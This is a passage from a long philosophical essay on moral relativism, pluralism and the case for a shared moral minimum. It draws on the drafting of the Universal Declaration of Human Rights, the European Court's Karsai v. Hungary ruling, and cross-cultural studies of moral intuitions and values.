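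Herskovits's worry was partly historical. He observed that slave owners had written some earlier declarations of liberty, and that colonised peoples had heard Europeans profess their love of freedom while denying it to them. Englund thinks that readers have been too quick to call Herskovits a relativist. Herskovits also complained that people consistently overlooked the similarities between cultures, while colonial rulers used the differences to govern, which suggests he didn't believe that cultures have little in common.

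Powerful people can write a good principle for bad reasons, or fail to live by it. Thomas Jefferson owned slaves, yet Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used Jefferson's Declaration of Independence to condemn it. The argument from power therefore doesn't prove a standard mistaken, but it is a reason to check whose interests the standard serves and to let the people who will live under it help write it. People who are left out may come to distrust the standard, as Englund found in Malawi. Activists there translated human rights into local languages without much consultation, and they emphasised civil and political liberties over social and economic rights. Many poor Malawians came to regard the whole idea of human rights with suspicion.

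Half a century later, the American Anthropological Association's members voted for a very different document, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which takes the Universal Declaration as its starting point. It recognises a right of people and groups to create and change their own ways of life, so long as they do not reduce other people's capacity to do the same. The 2020 statement adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of human rights on another. This leaves open the hard question of who decides whether a government has interpreted a right or violated it.

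The four grounds come apart most clearly if we imagine everyone coming to agree through free discussion, with nobody under pressure.

| Ground | What it gives us reason to protect | What free agreement would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Very little, without a further moral premise | Nothing, since people can share a standard |
| Pluralism | Different rankings of real goods | Perhaps the goods that everyone now ranked low |
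| Experiment and reversibility | The freedom to live and think differently | Examples to learn from, though dissent could revive them |
| Power | A fair say for weaker societies | Nothing, if those societies had an equal voice |

### Dissent within cultures

People who ask us to respect a culture's morality often assume that the culture has only one. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that cultures are not the unified wholes that relativists need, because their members interpret and criticise their own traditions. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb makes a similar argument from psychology, building on Elliot Turiel's work. She objects that calls for tolerance, including those of the anthropologist Richard Shweder, rely on the same assumption. She also cites a research review that found no large or systematic differences between societies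 that psychologists had labelled individualistic and collectivistic.

Wainryb and Turiel interviewed members of a Druze community in Israel in which men held authority over their wives and daughters. Many of the women and girls judged the arrangement unfair, even when they thought it wiser to obey. An observer who saw only their obedience could easily have reported that they shared the men's view.

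Suppose an official wants to respect the morality of a village where widows cannot inherit land. He asks the elders what the village believes. The elders decide who gets the land, and they tell him it belongs to the husband's family. A widow who thinks the rule unjust is not at the meeting. If the official leaves the rule alone out of respect for the culture, he has taken the elders' side in a dispute he never heard about. When the widow next complains, the elders can accuse her of betraying her own people and quote the official in support.

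This is a particular problem for relativism. If a group's accepted norms determine what is true for its members, the widow seems mistaken merely because she is in the minority. Gowans raises this problem for Wong by imagining a few Confucian families in an individualistic country like the United States. He expects Wong to reply that the families aren't mistaken, since they also belong to the Confucian tradition and are right by its standards. But many people belong to several groups with conflicting values, and Wong does not explain which group's values then count. The widow's position may be even harder to defend, because she may have no second tradition to appeal to.

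The other grounds for leaving moral variation in place have the same problem. A pluralist might allow the elders to rank family continuity above a widow's security, but she is the one who suffers for it. And if we distrust a standard because powerful countries wrote it, we should also distrust the elders' rule, because the elders are powerful in their own community. Englund notes that after colonial rule, those who refused to accept the Universal Declaration were typically the new political and military elites of Asia and Africa. They had their own reasons to dislike it, since it limits what governments may do to their citizens.

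Defenders of variation can reply that the widow's opinion is part of the variation, so respecting a culture would include respecting the people who are trying to change it. On Mill's argument, she most needs protection because she wants to try something her neighbours have not. The 1999 declaration commits the anthropologists to "protest and oppose" a society that denies its own members the chance to shape their culture.

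Defenders can add that outside pressure does not always help the people it is meant to help. The historian Lynn Thomas describes how, in 1956, a council of male elders in Meru, in colonial Kenya, banned the cutting of girls' genitals. Most foreign reformers would have applauded the ban, but many teenage girls defied it and cut one another. An outsider who assumed that the elders supported cutting and the girls opposed it would have been wrong about both groups, though the girls' defiance doesn't show that the practice was harmless.

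Mill suggested a test for such cases. He disliked Mormon polygamy, but he opposed using force against it so long as those who suffered under it did not ask outsiders for help and anyone dissatisfied was free to leave. This test is too weak. A woman with no money and nowhere to go is free to leave only in theory, and a child brought up to think that complaint is sinful may never ask for help. If we strengthen the test to require that people can really speak, learn about other ways of life and leave, it becomes a good answer to the objection. But every society would then have to give its members these freedoms, even if its traditional morality forbids them.

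## The case for a shared minimum with local variation

If every society must let its members speak, learn about other ways of life and leave, then some moral requirements already bind everyone. Defenders of a shared minimum accept these requirements and usually add a few more, such as bans on slavery and torture. Beyond that minimum, they think societies may differ about marriage, property or the care of the old without any of them being mistaken.

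The difficulty is deciding what belongs in the minimum. Isaiah Berlin called values universal if most people, in most places and at almost all times, hold them. The economist Amartya Sen called a value universal if people everywhere have reason to hold it, whether or not they do. Gandhi, for example, argued that non-violence was a universal value while knowing that many people did not value it. We could find a minimum in Berlin's sense by studying what people believe. We would have to argue for a minimum in Sen's sense, but we could use it to condemn a practice that every existing society accepts.

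### Four ways to fix the minimum

The anthropologist Richard Shweder, whose calls for tolerance Wainryb criticised, describes his view as universalism without uniformity. In a study he published in 1987 with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, people in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar and in Chicago judged the same 39 acts. The Brahmans of Bhubaneswar thought one of the worst was for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died. The Americans saw nothing wrong with it. But the Brahmans believed this put the father's soul at risk, and Americans also think sons should not harm their fathers.

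Like Berlin, Shweder thinks people everywhere can recognise many of the same goods, including justice, loyalty and sanctity, but that societies may rank them differently when they conflict. Societies may also differ in how they apply a general principle such as "protect the vulnerable", which doesn't specify who is vulnerable or what threatens them.

These universals rule out very little. Shweder has argued that Western critics misjudge female genital cutting, which many women value in societies that practise it, and exaggerate its dangers. A World Health Organization study of more than 28,000 women in six African countries later found that women with genital cutting, especially the more extensive kinds, had more complications in childbirth. Reich (2003), in *Liberal Pluralism?*, praises Shweder for showing readers how the practice could make moral sense to those who follow it. He adds that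 readers who see this may still return to their original judgement.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer looks for the minimum in what different moralities have in common. *Thick and Thin* (Walzer, 2019; first published in 1994) distinguishes the "thick" morality of a particular people, full of their own history, from a "thin" one that people can use across cultures. "Moral terms have minimal and maximal meanings", he writes (quoted in Rector, *Will We March with the World's Children?*). His example is a 1989 march in Prague, where demonstrators carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer, watching on television in America, knew at once that they wanted an end to official lies, arbitrary arrests and privileges for the party elite. He could have marched with them, though they might have disagreed with him about how to pay for health care.

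According to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, Walzer's minimum includes objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor. He thought that each culture has a whole morality and that outsiders notice some features recurring, not that cultures start from these objections and build on them. But the authority of husbands over wives has also recurred in a great many moralities, and Walzer would hardly want to include it. He could answer that wives' complaints about it recur too, but he would still need a reason other than frequency to include the complaints and exclude the authority.

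In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens with irreconcilable religions and philosophies could agree about justice through an overlapping consensus, in which they accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because she believes God wants faith to be free, and an atheist because he wants people to run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe often tolerated each other only while neither could win. In an overlapping consensus, each group would keep to the principles even if it became strong enough to ignore them.

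Rawls counted only "reasonable" doctrines, whose followers are willing to cooperate with others as free and equal citizens. He asked for less in relations between countries. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his list of human rights covers life, freedom from slavery, some freedom of conscience, personal property and equal treatment of like cases, but not the right to vote. He thought liberal countries should tolerate an imaginary country he called Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold the highest offices but other believers worship freely and the government consults every group.

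Martha Nussbaum starts from what a life worthy of human dignity requires. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten "capabilities", or things people should be able to do or be. They include living to a normal age, being safe from assault, forming attachments, planning one's own life, playing, and taking part in politics. She argues that governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in all ten, and that they cannot make up for a shortage of one with more of another. People need not use a capability once they have it. For example, a woman who chooses to fast is still able to eat, even if she is as hungry as a woman who is starving.

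Nussbaum allows countries to write the same capability into law in different ways. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States protects it, and she thinks both may be reasonable ways to secure free speech, given each country's history. She hopes her list will win an overlapping consensus, but her argument for the list does not depend on everyone already accepting it.

| Version | What fixes the minimum | What may vary |
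|---|---|---|
| Shweder | Goods that people in every society can recognise | How a society ranks and applies them |
| Walzer | Demands that recur in different moralities | Most questions about how to distribute goods |
| Rawls | Principles that reasonable people accept for their own reasons | Religion, philosophy and, between countries, the form of government |
| Nussbaum | What a life worthy of human dignity requires | How laws secure a capability, and whether people use it |

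### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The best-known attempt to write down a shared moral minimum began during the Second World War. The American Law Institute appointed lawyers and political scientists from "most of the principal cultures of the world" to see whether they could agree on a list of essential rights (American Law Institute, 1945). They did, and the Canadian lawyer John Humphrey drew on their list when he wrote the first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the United Nations.

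UNESCO meanwhile tried to find out whether thinkers from different traditions could agree on the foundations of human rights. According to Goodale's *Seventy-year-old views that remain contemporary* (2018), it sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires in March and April 1947 and received about sixty replies. Lo Chung-Shu wrote about a Confucian approach to human rights and S. V. Puntambekar about a Hindu one. Some replies were hostile. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought critics had destroyed the theory of natural rights behind earlier declarations, and the British poet Herbert Read doubted that any rights were universal.

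UNESCO published a selection of the replies in 1949. In his introduction, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

When UNESCO's committee sent its report to the UN Commission on Human Rights, most of the commission's members had not known about the survey. According to Goodale, some were angry, and the commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to pass the report on to member states. This contradicts the common retelling, in which the philosophers prepared the ground for the Declaration. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, calls Maritain's role in the drafting marginal, though Maritain knew some of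 the main drafters.

The diplomats reached a similar arrangement by themselves. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission, whose eighteen members included Charles Malik, a Lebanese Christian philosopher, and P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat who often cited Confucian ideas. When the drafters considered the first article, Brazil proposed adding that God had created human beings in his image. Chang objected that China had a large share of the world's population and traditions unlike those of the Christian West, yet he was not asking to have them mentioned. Brazil withdrew its proposal, and the drafters also removed a phrase that traced reason and conscience to "nature", which left believers and unbelievers free to supply their own explanations.

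On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, complaining among other things that the text did too little to oppose fascism and guarantee economic rights. South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid, also abstained, as did Saudi Arabia, which objected to the articles on marriage and on the freedom to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended that freedom by quoting the Qur'an.

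This vote is good evidence that people can agree on a list of rights without agreeing on the reasons, but weaker evidence of an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. The Declaration was not binding, so a government that disliked parts of it risked little by voting in favour. Much of Africa and Asia had no vote because it was still under colonial rule. The agreement later broadened. In 1993, 171 states meeting in Vienna declared the universal nature of human rights "beyond question", while accepting that national and regional differences mattered.

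The United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* is also not very minimal, since its thirty articles include a right to periodic holidays with pay. It presents these rights as "a common standard of achievement", which is closer to Sen's idea of a universal value than to Berlin's.

### The margin of appreciation

Courts have to decide how much variation a shared list of rights allows. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, but judges at the European Court of Human Rights give states some room to apply it differently, called the margin of appreciation. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), they upheld Britain's seizure of a book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex, although it was on sale in many other member states, reasoning that Europeans had no uniform conception of morals.

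The European Court of Human Rights' decision on assisted dying in *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024) shows how judges set the margin. Karsai had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), an incurable disease that destroys a person's ability to move but usually leaves the mind intact. He wanted to choose when to die, before he found his condition unbearable. He would have needed help, but Hungary punishes anyone who assists a suicide, even if the death takes place in a country that permits it. The court reasoned in four steps.

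1. Which right is at stake? Hungary argued that the right to private life did not cover a request for other people to act. The judges disagreed and applied that right, but they read it together with the right to life, which obliges states to protect vulnerable people.
2. How much do states agree? A survey covered 42 members. Five had laws permitting both euthanasia and assisted suicide, although Portugal's was not yet in force, and seven permitted some form of assisted suicide only. The judges noted a trend towards permission, but most members still treated assistance as a crime. This pointed to a wide margin.
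3. How important is the matter to the person? The judges accepted that Karsai's wish concerned "core aspects" of his private life. This pointed the other way, because the margin usually narrows when an important part of someone's existence is at stake.
4. How wide is the margin? The judges gave more weight to the disagreement among states, the moral sensitivity of the subject and the national authorities' knowledge of local conditions. They concluded that Hungary had a "considerable" margin, though not an unlimited one.

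The judges then asked whether Hungary had stayed within it. They accepted that legalising assisted dying could put pressure on vulnerable people. They also noted that palliative care, including sedation, could generally give patients like Karsai a peaceful death, and that he could refuse a ventilator once he needed one. Karsai had answered that sedation would take away what remained of his autonomy. The judges called his wish to avoid it a legitimate personal choice but held that this could not oblige Hungary to legalise assisted dying. By six votes to one, they found no violation of his right to private life, and added that the need for changes in the law should stay under review.

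The Court also accepts that Belgium permits assisted dying, which Hungary punishes. Martin (2024) explains in *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* that the judges had already decided in *Mortier v. Belgium* that permitting assisted dying does not in itself violate the right to life. But they found fault with Belgium because the board that reviewed such deaths lacked independence and a criminal investigation had taken too long. States may permit or prohibit assisted dying, but those that permit it must have safeguards against abuse.

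Two judges in Karsai's case wanted less variation but reached opposite conclusions. Judge Felici thought that the content of Convention rights does not depend on national law, and that Hungary had violated Karsai's rights. Judge Wojtyczek thought the right to life forbids assisted dying everywhere. He warned that a treaty whose meaning follows trends cannot protect people from bad trends. *Right to Self-determined Death, European Court, and European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) raises the related criticism that the Court may have abdicated its responsibility to protect rights uniformly.

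Counting states is the weakest part of the method. In the 1950s, gay men in West Germany complained under the same Convention about a law that made sex between men a crime, and they lost. In 1981, after most member states had repealed such laws, the Court ruled against a similar one in Northern Ireland. The West German law wronged its victims just as much, even though more governments had similar laws at the time. The best defence of counting is practical. The Court has no police force, and states may stop obeying judges who move far ahead of them. That is a reason for a court to be cautious, but it doesn't show that the cautious answer is morally right.

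### Whether a minimum can be fair to every culture

Herskovits's worry about the Universal Declaration applies to each of these proposals. An American philosopher wrote the list of ten capabilities. Rawls defined "reasonable" people as those willing to treat others as free and equal, so someone who believes in a divinely ordained hierarchy has no say in the consensus. Walzer makes a similar complaint about the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who looked for common ground in fair procedures for discussion. Walzer thinks those procedures presuppose much of a democratic way of life.

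The history of the Declaration is part of the reply. Hansa Mehta, an Indian campaigner for women's rights, persuaded the drafters to change "all men" to "all human beings". Latin American delegates pressed for social and economic rights. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Pakistan both appealed to Islam but disagreed about religious freedom, so there was no single Muslim position for the Declaration to contradict.

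Governments, like the elders who answered for the widow, speak for only some of their people. A Saudi woman who dreaded an arranged marriage in 1948 might have agreed more with the Declaration's article on free consent than with her government's objection to it. Refusing to write a list of rights would not have been neutral towards her. Nucci and Neblo (1998) argue that attempts to respect cultural differences have limits when they include no criteria for judging practices.

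These replies show that a list can have value beyond its authors' culture, but they do not justify every item on it. Paid holidays, for example, meant little in 1948 to a farmer who had no employer. We can test each item by asking whether the people it is meant to protect would want that protection if they could speak safely. This test rests on the moral judgement that their opinion should count for more than that of the people with power over them, and a defender of a shared minimum has to argue for that judgement openly.

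### Whether a minimum can settle hard cases

A list might avoid offending anyone by being too vague to decide anything. Nearly everyone condemns murder, but that doesn't settle whether abortion is murder. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, yet several governments did so on condition that it did not conflict with Islamic law. Karsai and the Hungarian government both claimed to be defending the equal worth of disabled people. He thought respecting him meant respecting his decision, while the government feared that allowing assisted dying would mean treating lives like his as less worthy.

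Walzer's marchers did not need a theory of justice to know that the secret police should stop arresting people for their opinions. Slavery, torture and massacre are also morally easy cases, yet they have caused enormous suffering. A shared minimum that helped people recognise and oppose them would be worth having even if it left assisted dying undecided, since a minimum that decided every case would leave no room for local variation.

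A minimum can also limit how societies handle the cases it leaves open. Belgium may permit euthanasia but must have independent reviews. Hungary may forbid it, but the judges thought that suffering as severe as Karsai's called for compassionate, high-quality palliative care. Both requirements protect patients while people continue to disagree about whether assisted dying is right.

This answer doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because people still have to interpret the prohibitions they agree on. Governments that torture prisoners usually deny it or call it something else. Anyone who wants to build on common values, including the designers of AI systems, has to choose between vague principles that nearly everyone accepts and specific ones that some people reject. Suppose parents plan to have their eight-year-old daughter's genitals cut. They accept that they should protect the vulnerable,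 and may believe they are doing so by making sure she can marry. Nussbaum's requirement of bodily integrity would forbid the cutting, but someone would have to persuade the parents to accept that requirement, or stop them if they did not.

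## How far moral intuitions differ and whether they are converging

Nearly everyone does seem to accept some vague moral principles. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' writings on 60 societies for moral opinions about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting property. In 3,460 paragraphs they found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours, all but one favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired people who stole openly because it showed they were not afraid. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

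The method made approval fairly easy to find. A paragraph counted as approving if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", even though either phrase could have been the ethnographer's own. Two of the authors did the first round of coding, knowing what their theory predicted. A third coder, who did not know the predictions, at first agreed with them only moderately, and hardly at all on fairness. But the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, never about whether that judgement was positive or negative, so stricter coding would probably have produced fewer observations but the same result.

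A more important limit is that Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly it approved or which behaviour it put first when two conflicted. Their impression was that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse. David Wong, in a comment published with the study, gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius and the later thinker Xunzi could both have approved of all seven behaviours, but Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

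The study supports a shared minimum in Berlin's sense, a list of things that most people in most places value, but it is not quite the list that defenders of a minimum want. Nearly every society approved of respecting property, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery. A slaveholder who demanded the return of a fugitive was appealing to one of the most widespread moral rules in the study. The list also leaves out much of what people argue about. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, points out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and he doubts that cooperation can explain the views about sex.

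### The same ranking of trolley cases

People's judgements of particular cases also have something in common. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website judged the switch, footbridge and loop versions of the trolley dilemma. In the loop, you can divert the trolley towards one worker, as in the switch, but his body stops it from reaching the other five. You therefore need him to be there, as in the footbridge, but you don't have to push anyone.

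In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case (81% approved, on average across countries), less willing in the loop case (72%) and least willing in the footbridge case (51%).

Two countries can rank the cases the same way and still reach opposite verdicts on one of them. Suppose that 90% of people in one country would pull the switch and 70% would push the man, while in another country the figures are 60% and 30%. A majority would push him only in the first country. Actual approval rates also varied considerably, especially for the footbridge case. They were generally lower in Asia, though Awad and colleagues warn that earlier studies may have exaggerated the gap by comparing China or Japan with the United States. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice someone, and Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing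 in Asia.

Awad and colleagues link these differences to relational mobility, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across the 23 countries with data, approval of sacrifice tended to be higher where relational mobility was higher (correlations of 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge). Other experiments have found that people trust someone less if he would kill one person to save five, so sounding like such a person may be risky where friends are hard to replace. The explanation is plausible, but the trust experiments took place in Western countries, where relational mobility is high. It also doesn't show whether people in less mobile societies have different intuitions or are just more careful about what they admit.

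The participants had chosen to visit the website, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Such people may resemble each other more than they resemble their compatriots, so the study could overstate how far whole populations agree. *Small-scale utilitarianism* provides some evidence from very different people, reporting high approval of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

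Awad and colleagues think the shared ranking reflects basic mental processes rather than culture. A 2025 paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, objects that they offer no evidence for this. Every society has to teach its children not to shove people into danger, so similar lessons could also produce the shared ranking.

The 51% figure for the footbridge means that people in the average country divided almost equally over whether to push the man. Even if every country had the same rate of approval, each would still be split roughly in half. Making moral intuitions uniform would therefore take nearly as much work within countries as between them.

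### Intentions and excuses

You will probably blame someone who takes your bag by mistake less than you would blame a thief. Psychologists had found this allowance for intentions so often that many thought it was universal, but almost all their evidence came from large industrialised societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested for it among 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

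Each participant heard stories in which someone hit a person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose, and in others by accident. Other versions did not mention his intention but gave him a motive to do it or avoid it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished, and how it would affect his reputation.

Overall, the odds of a rating one step harsher were about five times as high when the person had an intention or a motive. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Participants generally thought poisoning the well did the most harm, but in some societies they judged a man who did it by accident about as harshly as one who meant to.

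In every society studied, people were more lenient towards a man who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes reduced blame a great deal in Los Angeles but not in Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take some account of a person's reasons, but that societies differ over which reasons count and for which wrongs.

In another story, a man hit a weak person because he believed this was a praiseworthy way to toughen the victim up, and no society judged him more leniently for that belief. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people everywhere, or nearly everywhere, may hold a weak form of moral objectivism. But the man disagreed with his own community, so a relativist who thinks a community's standards bind its members could also condemn him. A better test would use a man whose whole community shared his belief.

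In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture), the anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study, for example because one story took place among strangers, although nearly everyone in Yasawa knows everyone else. The story may have made little sense to Yasawans. The samples were also small. With about 32 people in each society and four stories for each person, only about sixteen people per society would have judged any one kind of wrong at each level of intent, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of intentions.

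People who seem to ignore intentions may still understand them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to help repair the damage. But the same people distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs, including incest. Astuti and Bloch think they are considering both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. An outsider who asked only how bad the act was might not be able to tell which of these they were judging.

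These findings give some support to people who defend variation. A shared minimum that required courts to excuse accidents would seem obvious in Los Angeles but might have to be argued for in Yasawa. One that allowed self-defence would be much easier to agree on.

Cultures can also share moral intuitions that few people seeking common moral ground would want to build on. Daniel Fessler and colleagues, in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), found that people tended to condemn a wrong less if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority had approved of it. According to an article published by ProSocial World, Americans living in a city did this at least as much as people in several of the small-scale societies.

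### Different weights on the same concerns

Questionnaires about moral concerns also show both agreement and difference. Haidt and his colleagues developed the earlier list of suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity into moral foundations theory, which holds that moralities everywhere draw on a few basic concerns. The standard version lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews research in which people from South, East and South-East Asia gave more weight to loyalty and purity than people from North America and Western Europe did.

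Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, revised the theory using data from 25 populations. They found that questions about fairness had mixed up two separate concerns: equality, which means giving everyone the same, and proportionality, which means giving people what they have earned. The difference mattered in an experiment described by the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban. One player did three times as much work as another, and both then judged two ways of dividing the money. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally, so each favored the kind of fairness that paid them more.

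Atari and colleagues also found that the connections between concerns varied by population, so a concern closely connected to all the others in one could be marginal in another. This fits Berlin and Shweder's expectation that societies would rank shared goods differently. But the evidence is indirect, because people were rating general statements about themselves and about morality. Someone may say that purity matters a great deal to him and still react to a particular case much as his less devout neighbour does.

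### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers have argued about what findings like these show when taken together. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Joshua Knobe cited 30 studies that found an unexpected pattern of intuitions in one group of people and then found it again in another. His own best-known discovery is one such pattern. In one story, a company chairman who cares only about profit approves a plan that will harm the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the plan will help the environment instead, most people say that he did not help it intentionally. Researchers have found this asymmetry not only among American English speakers but also in several other languages and cultures.

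Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2023) that Knobe had given a misleading picture of the research. They pointed to many studies that report differences between cultures and other groups. In 2004, for example, they and two colleagues reported that American students and students in Hong Kong tended to disagree about whom a name refers to if most of what people believe about its bearer is false. Knobe's side often cites a 2001 study in which Stich and others reported that Americans of East Asian descent were more willing than other Americans to say that a person knows something when he is right only by luck. Several later studies failed to find this difference.

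Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a difference. Knobe was mainly interested in patterns, such as whether people blame the chairman more than they praise him. Stich and Machery also count differences in how many people give each answer. Both sides could therefore cite the trolley results, because the ranking was the same in all 42 countries but the rates of approval differed. Stich and Machery have the stronger argument about moral uniformity, because uniformity depends on the verdicts themselves, though the shared ranking may be more interesting to psychologists studying how minds work. The study of intentions is also a harder case for Knobe than the trolley study, because the pattern itself seemed to weaken or disappear in some societies. But that conclusion depends on small samples, and repeating the study with stories suited to each place would make it more secure.

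### Values since 1981

To find out whether moralities are converging, we need to compare the same societies at different times. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) did this using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Each of the survey's seven waves had new participants, and the study used the 40 questions about values that had appeared in every wave. These covered topics such as whether divorce or abortion can be justified, which qualities children should learn, and whether people had confidence in the churches.

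They measured divergence in three steps. They first converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1:

converted answer = (answer − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

An answer of 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 therefore becomes 3/9, or 0.33. They then averaged the answers for each country and calculated the standard deviation of those averages in each wave, which shows how widely the countries differ. If the standard deviation rises over time, countries are diverging on that question.

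Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 values. The spread of opinion on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141% between the first wave and the last. It rose by 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. Opinions on divorce, suicide and abortion were also among those that diverged most. The average increase in spread across all 40 values was much smaller, at about 0.004 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1, because some values converged.

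Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the trend with Australia and Pakistan.

| | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children: Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Obedience is an important quality in children: Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1): Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1): Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Their description of the two countries' early answers as "not so different" fits obedience but hardly fits divorce, where the gap was already 0.35. The countries then moved in opposite directions on obedience, and on divorce both became more accepting, but Australia changed much faster. Hong Kong and Canada also grew further apart while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap grew by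 half.

Divergence of the second kind could be temporary. If Hong Kong is following Canada with a delay, the gap will close once Canadian opinion stops changing. Jackson and Medvedev, however, are inclined to think that regions are modernising in different ways. They found that rich countries had more unusual values than poor ones overall, but the link appeared in Europe and was not significant in Asia or Africa. They suggest that growing wealth led Western countries to value individual freedom more and may have encouraged other countries to affirm their own traditions, but they say more research is needed to establish whether wealth caused these changes.

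A widening spread is consistent with studies that found a worldwide shift in one direction, because countries can all move the same way while those furthest ahead move fastest. Jackson and Medvedev cite earlier research reporting that 18 countries moved towards values typical of rich Western countries between the 1990s and the 2010s.

The largest percentages need some caution because the survey covered few countries at the start. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had data on 11 countries for the first wave and 52 for the last, so part of a rise between those waves could reflect the addition of new countries. The general trend also appeared when they looked only at the 18 countries that had taken part in at least five waves, and at 33 countries with data from each of the last three full decades. Those 33 countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not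 change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the seven values that diverged most, the spread grew mainly up to the fifth wave and then levelled off. The study is therefore not evidence that the world is still moving apart. The survey's organisers planned an eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, which should help to show whether the plateau has lasted.

Neighbouring countries seem to show a different pattern. Geographic proximity became a better predictor of similar values, with the standardised effect rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Jackson and Medvedev take this to mean that values converged within regions while diverging between them. This evidence is indirect, because neighbours would also look relatively more similar if regions moved apart while differences within each region stayed the same. But Jackson and Medvedev also cite studies in which European Union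 members became more alike over time.

Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some places and falling in others. But countries whose citizens agreed more tended to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway were examples, as were China and Ghana, where people had come to agree on different values. So a government that makes its citizens more alike could make the world as a whole less uniform.

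The study offers little support for the expectation that trade, travel and television would bring moral agreement by themselves, so people who want more uniformity would probably have to work for it. It gives some reassurance to those who fear that globalisation is erasing moral differences, at least for this period and these 40 questions. But it also makes it harder to defend a shared moral minimum based on what people already believe, because some of the widest new gaps concern how much freedom individuals should have.

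### Surveyed values and moral intuitions

Values surveys do not measure moral intuitions directly. Someone who tells an interviewer that divorce is never justifiable may still feel at once that her cousin was right to leave a violent husband. Respondents also have time to think, and may say what they believe a respectable person should say. If it became safer to express an unpopular opinion in one country and more dangerous in another, the two countries' answers could diverge even if nobody's reactions had changed. Some answers, such as choosing obedience as an important quality for children, express a priority rather than a judgement that a particular act is wrong.

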